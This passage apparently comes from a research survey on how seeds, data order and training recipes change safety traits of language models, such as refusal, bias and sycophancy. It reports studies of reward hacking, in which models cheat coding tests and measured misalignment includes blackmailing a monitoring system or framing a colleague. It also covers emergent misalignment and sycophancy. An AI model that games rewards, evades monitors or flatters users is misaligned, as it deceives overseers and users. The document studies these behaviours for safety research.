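Random sampling of answers can't account for most of the 15.7 points, though. Each of the 24 questions had 100 answers, so the average had a standard error of at most 1 point, and the averages of thirty identical runs would typically span about 4 points. If every run answered the same questions, the runs must have differed on some of them, in opposite directions that cancelled out over a larger set. Jordan's image classifiers also had nearly equal accuracy but made different mistakes. The result is therefore good evidence that the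 runs had similar average alignment, but not that they had similar response profiles.

The metric also misses some differences in the average. If two runs have almost the same loss and the better-aligned one has the slightly higher loss, the pair doesn't count, however far apart their scores are.

Zhang and colleagues used one model and one dataset, and they report no comparison between seeds. A schedule is part of the recipe, so their experiment concerns path dependence only in Hebbar and Hubinger's broader sense. The financial data had a strong effect, with average alignment scores of about 18 out of 100 on the harmfulness questions. The schedule might have more effect on a model nearer the threshold, such as Llama-3.1-70B trained on insecure code.

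In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to give harmful advice in one domain without becoming broadly misaligned, but only if training includes an extra penalty. The broadly misaligned solution has a lower loss and is more robust to small perturbations, so most runs would probably converge on it if trained for long enough, though they could reach it at different times.

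Rao and colleagues found an apparently strong effect of training history that came at least partly from a difference in answer length rather than from the order of the training phases. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. The safe advice realigned the model within about 40 examples, and the second round of harmful advice no longer misaligned it. However, the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

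### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Models can also become misaligned through *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in reinforcement learning without doing the task as intended. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The system prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests run. The misalignment score averages ten measures, including how often the model uses blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frames a colleague for a violation.

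Five runs started from the original model, and four started from a version that had first been trained on synthetic documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were supposed to prevent misalignment, but the four runs had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55) than the other five (0.25 to 0.36).

Jose and Stastny tested this difference by treating each run as one observation. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four, and no other division gives a difference in means as large as the real one, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. They note that the error bars in their main figure are computed from test samples pooled across all runs and can understate the variation between runs. With three runs per condition, this two-sided test could not give a p-value below 0.1, so no result would be significant at the 5% level.

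The four runs appear to share a single document-trained model, so the test doesn't measure any variation that a different seed in the document training might have caused.

Some runs from the original model never learned to hack, and their misalignment did not rise. Chance therefore affects the outcome partly by determining whether a run learns to hack. In the runs that did learn, nearly every response was a hack by the end, so how often they hacked doesn't explain the remaining spread in their misalignment scores.

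When a run discovers the hack seems to matter less than in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment. The training method compares several responses to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Once all the responses are successful hacks, their rewards are equal and the model stops changing. A run that discovers the hack early therefore gets little more training in hacking than one that discovers it late. In the runs that started from the document-trained model, misalignment stayed flat from the point when all the responses were successful hacks until the end of training.

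In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result from Anthropic, whose reward-hacking models became strongly misaligned on every test. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, all their models learned to hack consistently, but misalignment did not appear reliably across models or runs. A developer who sees reward hacking in two runs should therefore test both for misalignment.

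### Internal features across seeds

Runs that differ in how often they misbehave may still have changed in the same way internally. In a small informal check, a researcher fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on harmful data with three seeds each, then listed the 200 *features* (patterns in the model's activations that can often be linked to a concept) that changed most in each run. The three Llama runs had 145 of these features in common, and the three Qwen runs had 158.

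Earlier work on a single run of each model had picked out ten features related to misalignment. For Llama, all ten appeared in the lists of all three seeds. For Qwen, five appeared in all three lists and nine in at least two. The cut-off at 200 is arbitrary, and a feature ranked 199th in one run and 201st in another would count as missing from the second. When the researcher looked for one seed's top 100 features in another seed's top 200, 93% to 100% were there.

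This fits the idea that fine-tuning on a given dataset tends to lead to the same broad solution whatever the seed. But the check covers only three runs per model, all from the same starting weights, and it doesn't measure how often each run gave misaligned answers. Two runs could change the same features by different amounts, so one could stay below the level at which harmful answers appear.

Changing the dataset can make a larger difference than changing the seed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports exceptions to the earlier finding that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same misalignment direction in their activations. Removing a model's own misalignment direction made it less misaligned, but removing the direction found in a version of the same base model fine-tuned on insecure code made it more misaligned. A monitor built around one direction might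 therefore work on a model trained with another seed but fail on one trained on different data.

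## Data order and curriculum effects on refusal

In the jailbreak study, pretraining runs that shared a random data order were no more alike in their refusals than runs with different orders. But a random shuffle spreads each kind of text evenly over training. A developer can instead put all the safety text in one place, such as the end of pretraining, and there is some evidence that this affects refusal.

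### Six branches from one checkpoint

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether the last text in pretraining affects how a model responds to later training. They made six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint trained on about 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens (about 1% as many) from a different source. The sources were general web text, web text chosen by another filter (DCLM), writing about norms and how AI models should behave, mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, and safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

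All six branches then went through the same post-training, with three seeds each. They were first fine-tuned on 100,000 instruction examples, including some refusals, and then trained with preference optimization on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset that doesn't target safety.

The team measured refusal on three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe part of XSTest. After supervised fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% on average and the safety branch 88.2%. The two branches also scored within about a point of each other on capability and instruction following. After preference optimization, the web branch refused about 57% and the safety branch about 64%.

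Lu and colleagues call the six branches statistically indistinguishable after supervised fine-tuning, which is a little too strong. All five comparisons with the safety branch gave p-values above 0.05, but three were between 0.069 and 0.083, and with three seeds, such tests can detect only large differences. A joint test of all six branches gave $F = 3.3$ ($p \approx 0.04$). The branches probably differed slightly after fine-tuning, though much less than after preference optimization ($F = 16.4$).

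The test also used only each model's most probable response, so the branches may already have differed in how likely they were to refuse. Sampling each model repeatedly before preference optimization might have revealed this difference.

### Refusal erosion and protection

Let $R_b(\theta)$ be the share of prompts in benchmark $b$ that a model with weights $\theta$ refuses. For branch $c$, let $\theta_c^{S}$ be the weights after supervised fine-tuning and $\theta_c^{PT}$ the weights after the next stage. *Refusal erosion* is the refusal lost in that stage:

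$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^{S}) - R_b(\theta_c^{PT}).$$

*Protection* is how much less a branch loses than the web branch:

$$P_b(c) = E_b(\text{web}) - E_b(c).$$

The final refusal rate alone can't show whether a model lost refusal slowly or just started with more of it. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained models either on hard refusals or on responses that explain why the particular request is harmful, and then fine-tuned them further. With Qwen2.5-7B, the further fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses from 49% to 75% in the model trained on hard refusals and from 29% to 59% in the model trained on explanations. The model trained on explanations ended up safer only because it started safer, since its share of harmful responses rose by 30 points and the other model's rose by 26. In another test, with safety data from BeaverTails, explanations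 did slow the loss of refusal, with a rise of 26 points compared with 38 for hard refusals.

In Lu's experiment, overall erosion was 32.2 points for the web branch and 24.0 for the safety branch, which therefore lost 8.2 points less. The safety branch started slightly lower, so a better start can't explain its smaller loss.

The difference also appeared when both branches were trained with reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. The web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1. They learned the task about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% correct), so the safety branch didn't keep more of its refusals by learning less. On a second arithmetic task, the web branch lost 18.2 points and the safety branch lost 10.5.

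It is less clear what in the safety text provides the protection. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text but had no consistent effect, so copying those phrases probably does not explain it. However, the final refusal rates of the branch trained on synthetic educational text, which has no particular connection to safety, did not differ significantly from the safety branch's ($p = 0.59$).

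### Swapping the order

The six branches saw different text, so their recipes differ, and comparing them doesn't test path dependence in the strict sense. For that, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same 500 million tokens of DCLM web text and the same 500 million tokens of safety text, in opposite orders. The table gives the erosion under preference optimization, in percentage points:

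| Text before post-training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest (unsafe) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, then safety | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety, then DCLM | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |
| Web only | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety only | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

Reversing the order changed the average by 15 points, nearly twice the difference between the web and safety branches. With the safety text first, the model lost about as much refusal as the web branch on two benchmarks and more on the third. So 500 million tokens of ordinary web text were enough to remove the safety text's protection. About a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts also appear in the sources of the safety text, but the other two benchmarks have almost no overlap and show the same pattern.

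The main weakness is that the three seeds vary only the post-training. Each order seems to have had a single pretraining run, so the error bars don't measure how much reshuffling within each 500 million tokens would change the result. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because a third branch that ended with safety text and trained on each document only once also lost less refusal than the web branch on every benchmark.

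### How far the effect extends

The protection shrinks as the final window becomes a smaller part of pretraining. On the full prompt sets, it was 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true value could be zero. Later checkpoints might also be harder to change for some other reason, but shortening the window at the early checkpoint had a similar effect. The protection there was still clear with a window of 50 million tokens but almost disappeared with 5 million.

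If the effect depends on safety text's share of the training tokens, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the 1% used in the main experiment. Lu's safety corpus has 219 million tokens. The result may therefore be weak evidence about a short final stage in a large model, although many developers now devote far more than 1% of pretraining to a special final mixture.

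The protected model also refuses more harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the safety branch's refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web branch's, compared with 3.1 points less on AdvBench. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' responses were. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than safety. But when the team repeated the experiment with Pythia 1B, the protection was 14.8 points and the two branches refused harmless prompts about equally often (37.8% and 37.7%).

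The team detected refusals by searching the first 300 characters of each response for ten phrases such as "I cannot". This method counts a response that apologises and then complies as a refusal. WildGuard, which classifies responses by their meaning, gave the same result in 97–99% of cases. Average protection over five sets of prompts was 8.2 points with WildGuard and 9.3 with the phrase search. The phrase search therefore doesn't create the effect, but on AdvBench the effect was 1.4 points with WildGuard, compared with 3.1 with the phrase search.

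### When to introduce safety data in pretraining

Lu's swap compares two adjacent windows near the end of a short pretraining run. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing of safety interventions over a whole run. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting each model on text with the harmful pages removed. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added versions of the harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with example refusals and, in some models, a tag marking harmful text. A fourth model never received these additions.

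With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were generally the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after fine-tuning on maths problems, where starting at 20% worked best. With a search method that discards continuations the model predicts will be tagged as harmful, starting at 0% was best instead, perhaps because that model had the most training with the tag.

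These models differ in the amount of safety data as well as timing, because an earlier start means more safety data. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer, so timing must matter too. This would be convincing if each schedule had several pretraining runs, but each appears to have had only one. The error bars for ordinary sampling come from sampling each model's responses five times, so they don't measure variation between pretraining runs. In the jailbreak study, average compliance varied between pretraining runs of the same recipe, and similar variation here could easily make a middle schedule look safest.

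*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared adding synthetic text about AI behaviour throughout pretraining with adding it only in the last 9% or the last 1%. Late insertion had the larger effect on the base models. After post-training, the model trained on this text throughout gave the fewest misaligned answers, 13.2% compared with 15.2% for the model that saw it only in the last 1%. This difference is small and could be due to chance, but the best schedule for the base model was not clearly the best after post-training.

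The effect of a late addition to pretraining may also not survive later training that contradicts it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a model learned from 190 million tokens of documents to put a charter of rules above profit. After fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, it followed the charter in 90% of conflicts between the two, but when 2% of the examples favoured profit, it followed the charter in only 13%. Lu's experiments don't show whether the protection would survive training that targeted refusal, because neither the preference optimization nor the reinforcement learning in them did.

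### Order and seed in sequential fine-tuning

Order effects are easier to study in fine-tuning, where a complete rerun takes little compute. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on pairs of one safety task and one capability task, in both orders, with three seeds. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions without social bias, and responding well to criticism of unsafe remarks. In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the safety task after capability training than it forgot of the capability task after safety training. For example, accuracy on the bias questions fell by 43 points after training on science questions, but science accuracy fell by only 1 point in the opposite order. These are mostly tests of accuracy, so they don't establish the same asymmetry for refusal.

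Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured refusal in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, varying both task order and seed. They fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. A judge then measured the *attack success rate*, the share of 240 harmful requests that a model fulfilled. Before fine-tuning, this rate was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama. After all three tasks, it was between 57.9% and 76.2% for Mistral and between 19.6% and 52.1% for Llama, depending on the order.

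They also tried two ways of preserving safety, both using the same 500 examples of harmful and harmless requests alongside every task. One trained the model on suitable responses to them. The other, *distillation*, trained it to keep its original token probabilities on those examples. The standard deviations of the final attack success rate, in points, were:

| Model | Training | Across three orders | Across three seeds |
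|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Tasks only | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| Mistral | With safety examples | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | With distillation | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama | Tasks only | 16.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama | With safety examples | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama | With distillation | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Without a safeguard, order mattered far more than the seed. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, but the task-only condition covers all six possible orders. Comparing the variance across orders with the variance across seeds gives p-values of about 0.03 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. This assumes that seeds matter equally for every order, but the three seeds were compared for only one order. Running every order with every seed would have tested that assumption.

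The last task explains most of the variance between orders, 61% for Mistral and 91% for Llama, and ending with science questions was worst for both models. For Llama, science questions raised the attack success rate by less than 5 points as the first task, but by 13 or 22 points as the last. With a second seed, Mistral's ranking by last task stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst shrank from about 13 points to 8.

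With safety examples in every stage, order mattered no more than the seed did. Part of the reduction is a floor effect, because attack success rates of about 1% have little room to vary. The safety examples also raised Mistral's refusal rate on the harder set of harmless prompts from 13.0% to 66.4%.

Order within a single fine-tuning stage may matter less, but the evidence is poor. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tried four orderings of refusals and harmless examples and found none consistently better. They note that their software reshuffled the data by default, so the model may not have seen the examples in the intended order. Their null result therefore can't show that order is unimportant. Anyone testing a curriculum should log the examples in each batch during training to check the order the model received.

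### Testing runs before and after a shared stage

If Lu and colleagues had stopped after supervised fine-tuning, they would have concluded that the final pretraining text barely affects refusal. Researchers who test only the finished models in a replicate study can make the same mistake, particularly if other people will fine-tune those models later. They can avoid it by testing each run, giving all the runs the same further training, and testing them again.

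Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results contain six small tests of this kind, because each pair of orders that differ only in the first two tasks ends with the same third task. The table shows the gap in attack success rate between the two orders, in points:

| First two tasks, in either order | Shared third task | Mistral, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and summaries | Science questions | 6.3 → 1.6 | 0.0 → 8.8 |
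| Science questions and summaries | Code | 2.9 → 9.2 | 16.7 → 5.0 |
| Code and science questions | Summaries | 12.5 → 11.3 | 12.5 → 5.9 |

The shared task narrowed four of the gaps and widened two. The two Llama models in the first row had identical rates after training on the same two tasks in opposite orders, but they were 8.8 points apart after the shared task. That gap is only suggestive, since it is less than two standard errors with one seed per order and 240 prompts. But a shared stage can hide a difference as well as reveal one, so the second test can't replace the first.

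The added stage should resemble what will happen to the model in practice and shouldn't target the disposition being measured. For refusal, fine-tuning on harmless instructions or maths problems is a reasonable choice. The amount of refusal a model loses may also depend on the fine-tuning seed, as it did in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, so each run should go through the added stage with several seeds, using the same set for every run.

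This design needs more responses than a single test because protection combines four measured refusal rates, whose sampling variances add. With 500 independent responses per rate and rates near 70%, the standard error is about 2 points for each rate and about 4 for protection. An 8-point effect like Lu's would then be barely detectable with one seed. Testing at several points during the added stage is also worthwhile, because two runs that end with the same refusal rate may have reached it at different speeds.

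## Values, biases and sycophancy across runs

Researchers measure bias and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts, by asking a model the same question in two versions. The control version is neutral, and the treatment version adds something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a stated user opinion or a different framing. The score is the difference between the answers. A single answer can show whether a model refuses a request, but not whether it is biased or sycophantic. If a model endorses a tax cut to a user who favours it, for example, it might have given the same answer to everyone.

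In one test, Itzhak and colleagues ask the model to act as a manager deciding what share of the testing equipment to give to a new protocol. In the treatment version, they first ask whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model then chooses a higher share than in the control version, it shows anchoring, or over-reliance on a number it saw first.

### The noise in a difference

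A difference between two measured rates is noisier than either rate. Let $p_T$ and $p_C$ be the rates of some answer in the treatment and control versions, each measured from $n$ independent responses. The variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_T - \hat p_C) = \frac{p_T(1-p_T)}{n} + \frac{p_C(1-p_C)}{n}.$$

Suppose a model gives a particular answer 40% of the time in the neutral version and 60% of the time when the user favours it, with 500 responses to each. Each rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the 20-point difference between them has a standard error of 3.1 points. Comparing two runs involves four rates, which raises the standard error to 4.4 points. The measured effects for two equally sycophantic runs would differ by more than 8.6 points by chance about one time in twenty.

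Comparing two opposite opinions gives a stronger signal than comparing one opinion with a neutral version. If each opinion moves the answer by 20 points in its own direction, the difference is 40 points instead of 20, with about the same noise.

Some scores also depend on the model's baseline. In simplified form, most of the bias scores that Itzhak and colleagues use are

$$m = k\,\frac{a_C - a_T}{\max(a_C, a_T)},$$

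where $a_C$ and $a_T$ are the control and treatment answers and $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that the expected bias is positive. An anchor that raises the answer from 10% to 20% scores 0.5, but one that raises it from 70% to 80% scores only 0.125. Two runs could therefore shift equally in response to an anchor and still get very different scores.

### Cognitive biases across fine-tuning seeds

Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 cognitive biases in OLMo-7B and T5-11B after fine-tuning each model separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds per combination. Bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did. The standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the biases, was between 0.08 and 0.13 for the four combinations, on a scale from −1 to 1. Sampling noise explains little of this, because 30 of the biases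 had 1,000 test cases each, and the average of 1,000 independent scores on that scale has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

Itzhak and colleagues call these fluctuations mild, but many of the biases were near zero in every run, which lowers the average. Others changed a great deal:

| Bias | Model and data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (preferring existing arrangements) | OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
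| Negativity (giving bad news more weight) | OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| Endowment (overvaluing what one owns) | T5, Flan | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| In-group (favouring one's own group) | T5, Flan | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |

In 9 of the 128 combinations of bias, model and dataset, one seed scored 0.1 or higher and another scored −0.1 or lower. One of the three OLMo runs in the table favoured the status quo and the other two favoured change, but all three scored almost the same on MMLU, a knowledge test (45%, 46% and 45%).

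Itzhak and colleagues assume that randomness in fine-tuning affects only how a bias appears in the output and doesn't change the underlying bias from pretraining. They think their results support this because the average over three seeds resembles the original model, which its developers had fine-tuned in full. But averaging would reduce the differences between seeds whether they were superficial or deep, so the resemblance doesn't test the assumption. A better start would be to split the scenarios into two halves and score each run on both. If the OLMo run that scored 0.27 for status quo bias is positive on both halves, and the other two runs are negative on both, the seeds have produced different dispositions. Giving all three runs the same further training would then show whether the difference lasts.

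The resemblance is also loose. The averaged scores correlate at only 0.49 with the original OLMo model and 0.59 with the original T5 model. For OLMo, with only 32 biases, the correlation is not clearly lower than expected from the variation between seeds. If that variation counts as noise, the 32 scores have a reliability of about 0.55 for one run and 0.79 for the three-run average. By Spearman's formula, the average would then correlate at about $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.79} = 0.66$ with a fourth run of the same recipe.

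For T5, the change of recipe probably mattered more than differences between runs. The original model scored −0.58 on the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long, while the three new runs scored −0.09, 0.11 and −0.05. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA and cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, and either change could explain the gap.

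### Base model or instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by treating each model's scores as a vector and grouping the models by pretrained model and, separately, by instruction data. They compared the groupings by *silhouette score*. If a model's average distance is $a$ to the others in its group and $b$ to the other group, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A value near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a value near 0 means no real grouping.

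The average silhouette was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The pretrained model therefore matters more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is still low. Models with the same pretrained base were nearly as far apart on average (1.18) as models with different bases (1.33). When the vectors had a separate score for each scenario, the silhouettes were closer, at 0.066 for pretrained model and 0.034 for instruction data, and both were statistically significant.

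However, the significance test is too lenient. It shuffles the labels of individual models, which separates seeds that share both a base model and a dataset. If those seeds resemble each other, any grouping that keeps them together will beat most shuffles. There are only three ways to divide the four combinations of base model and dataset into two pairs, so the split by base model would come out best by chance a third of the time. Itzhak and colleagues got the same result with six fully fine-tuned models that other groups had built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B (0.096 compared with 0.014). The two results would occur together by chance about one time in nine.

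Even if the effect is real, the design can't show what in pretraining causes it. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text, and each is a single pretraining run. In the jailbreak study, a new run on the same data changed refusal profiles substantially, and changing the data as well added far less. Itzhak and colleagues suggest reducing biases by choosing pretraining data more carefully. That would help if the text causes the biases, but not if they mostly depend on chance events during pretraining.

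### Gender bias across pretraining seeds

Earlier experiments with BERT did vary the pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues trained five small classifiers on top of the frozen model from each of their 25 pretraining runs to decide whom a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias in much the same way as D'Amour and colleagues, using 60 occupations. Accuracy was 62.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points across pretraining seeds, while the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

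The classifiers' own seeds explain little of this range. When the bias was averaged over the five classifiers for each pretraining seed, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if pretraining made no difference. The team then trained 25 new classifiers on each of a few pretraining runs. The average bias was 0.368 for pretraining seed 0 and 0.571 for seed 1, a difference of 0.203 ($p = 0.009$).

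That difference is larger than the effect of a treatment designed to reduce the bias. Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining all 25 models on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261 ($p = 0.001$). They could detect this drop because they compared each model with its own earlier version. A researcher who compared a treated model from one seed with an untreated model from another could easily have concluded that the treatment did nothing or made the bias worse.

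They also pretrained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start, and the average fell further, to 0.192. This further drop was not significant when the test accounted for the choice of both seeds and occupations ($p = 0.13$). Accounting only for the choice of seeds gave $p = 0.005$, which overstates the evidence for the drop.

### Reward models that disagree

Variation between pretraining runs can also affect a chat model through its *reward model*, which developers train on human preferences to score responses during reinforcement learning. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size had different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team fine-tuned each model five times on each task,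 producing 25 reward models per task and size.

Preference data determine only how responses to the same prompt compare. Two reward models can therefore imply the same preferences even if one scores every response to a given prompt higher. To make scores comparable across models, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps the sum of the scores for each pair of responses close to zero.

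On held-out preference data for a helpful assistant, the 25 largest reward models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when one reward model picked the best of many responses to each prompt, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its picks significantly lower than reward models from the same pretraining run did. This gap persisted in larger models. For both helpfulness and summarization, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

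Reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse. As a summarization model was trained against one reward model, different reward models' rankings of its outputs became less correlated, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. The summarization model was adapting to that one reward model in particular. Replicate reinforcement-learning runs that all use the same reward model therefore miss a source of variation that a developer would see after retraining everything.

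Averaging the scores of five reward models helped, and it helped more when the models came from different pretraining runs. But all the models shared some errors. For example, assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats with every combination of reward models. Sycophancy could be a shared error or one that varies between reward models. If human raters consistently prefer responses that agree with them, every reward model will probably learn to reward agreement. If the preference data don't determine whether agreement should be rewarded, the amount of sycophancy may depend on the reward model's seed.

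### Whether decisions depend on stated reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that changing the random seed in reinforcement learning can reverse the sign of a behavioural measure. They trained Qwen3-8B to write out its reasoning and then decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. To test whether the reasoning affects the decision, they cut the reasoning off halfway in one version and replaced it with neutral filler of the same length in another. The original model changed its decision in 27.7% of cases with half the reasoning and in 40.3% with filler. They call this 12.6-point difference the dependence gap, and it measures how much the content of the reasoning supports the decision.

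They trained three seeds with a reward for correct decisions. Another three earned a bonus whenever the decision was correct and differed from the one the model made with its reasoning cut short. The dependence gaps, in points, were:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| With the bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

In the run with the negative gap, half the original reasoning disturbed the decision more than filler did. Measurement noise alone doesn't explain the difference between runs. The p-values that Mendi and Bent report for the first two runs imply standard errors of about 2 points, while the three runs in the first row have a standard deviation of 9 points.

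All six gaps differ significantly from zero, but a study with one run per reward could have reported very different effects of the bonus, depending on the seed. The bonus appears to raise the gap by 18 points with seed 2 and lower it by 4.7 with seed 3. The averages are 2.9 and 8.4, and their difference has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus works. Mendi and Bent conclude that comparisons of rewards should treat the training run, not the test item, as the unit of analysis. The result also matters for oversight, because a model's written reasoning could be a useful guide to its decisions in one run and a poor one in the next.

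### What "seeds" mean in studies of sycophancy

Evidence on how much sycophancy varies between training runs seems to be thin. Several papers on sycophancy report results for multiple seeds, but the seeds control something other than training:

- *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tests two finished models three times each and finds agreement near 100%. It describes this as minimal sensitivity to random initialization, but the models' weights were the same in every test.
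- In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), the seed determines which wrong answer other speakers urge on the model. The rate at which the model gives in ranges from 75.75% to 79.50% over three seeds.
- In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), three seeds generate random directions in the model's activations, as a control for a direction linked to sycophancy.

Other experiments train several models but vary the training setup. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies one training method to five base models to check that sycophancy falls in all of them. This tests whether the method works on different models but doesn't measure how much its effect varies across repeated runs on the same model.

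*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to emphasise or suppress 20 randomly chosen values, such as self-expression and clinical precision. With a neutral reward, the model agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time. For some values, emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, and for others it led to less. Each rate comes from 3,328 responses, so its standard error is under 1 percentage point if the responses are independent. But the error bars only cover variation within each condition, not differences between training runs. Repeating the neutral condition with several seeds would show how large those differences are and how many of the smaller effects could be due to chance.

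Lu and colleagues tested their six pretraining branches for sycophancy with questions about language research, philosophy and politics. The ranking of the branches changed depending on whether the team scored agreement by the probability of the agreeing answer with the chat format, the same probability without it, or the answer the model generated. Tests of personality and stated values also showed no consistent pattern across branches. Lu and colleagues treat both results as null, which is reasonable, though comparing these branches provides only weak evidence about variation between runs of one recipe.

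*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeats one fine-tuning run five times, each time drawing new documents from the same pool, and compares how often the resulting models prefer comprehensions to loops, two ways of writing the same code. The total amount of text stays fixed because changing it also changed the models' behaviour. The paper's main results use one fine-tuning run per setting, and a learned coding preference may vary more or less across runs than a political one.

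### A replicate experiment on sycophancy

The 150 post-trained models from the jailbreak study are public, so researchers could measure sycophancy across runs without training anything.

The test could use 400 questions with two possible answers, half of them factual and half on contested political or moral issues. Each question needs three versions: one with no user opinion, one in which the user favours answer A, and one in which the user favours answer B. For run $j$ and question $i$, the score is

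$$s_{ji} = P_j(A \mid \text{user favours } A) - P_j(A \mid \text{user favours } B).$$

A model that ignores the user scores 0, and one that always agrees scores 1. The neutral version gives the model's stated position on the contested questions and its accuracy on the factual ones, so the same data would show whether stated values vary between runs.

The answer options should swap positions in half of the samples, because models can favour a letter regardless of its content. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, one random change to the activations moved a model's preference for the letter A by 0.66 in log-odds but its sycophancy by only 0.03. The scoring rule also needs to be fixed in advance, given how Lu's rankings changed. Generated answers are the natural choice to score, since users see them.

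With 20 responses to each version, a model's average score would have a standard error of at most 0.8 points. This would take 24,000 responses per model, or about 54 GPU-hours for all 150 models at the speed of the jailbreak study. The nested variance model would separate the effects of recipe, pretraining run and post-training seed. Pooled over the 25 data recipes, the estimate for pretraining runs would have 50 degrees of freedom, enough to determine the standard deviation of the base-model averages to within about 25%. Scores on single questions would have standard errors of up to 16 points, so comparing response profiles would require Spearman's correction.

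These models have only a billion parameters and may be unable to answer many factual questions. A model that is guessing has little basis for contradicting the user, so the test should use questions that most of the runs answer correctly in the neutral version.

None of the 150 models went through reinforcement learning, so testing the effect of the reward model would require new training. Eisenstein and colleagues released their pretrained T5 models, and a team could build one reward model on each of the five pretraining runs of a given size. Training the same chat model against each reward model with three seeds would take 15 reinforcement learning runs. If sycophancy varied much more between reward models than between seeds with the same reward model, developers measuring how much it can vary would need to retrain the reward model as well.

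## Goals learned from ambiguous training data

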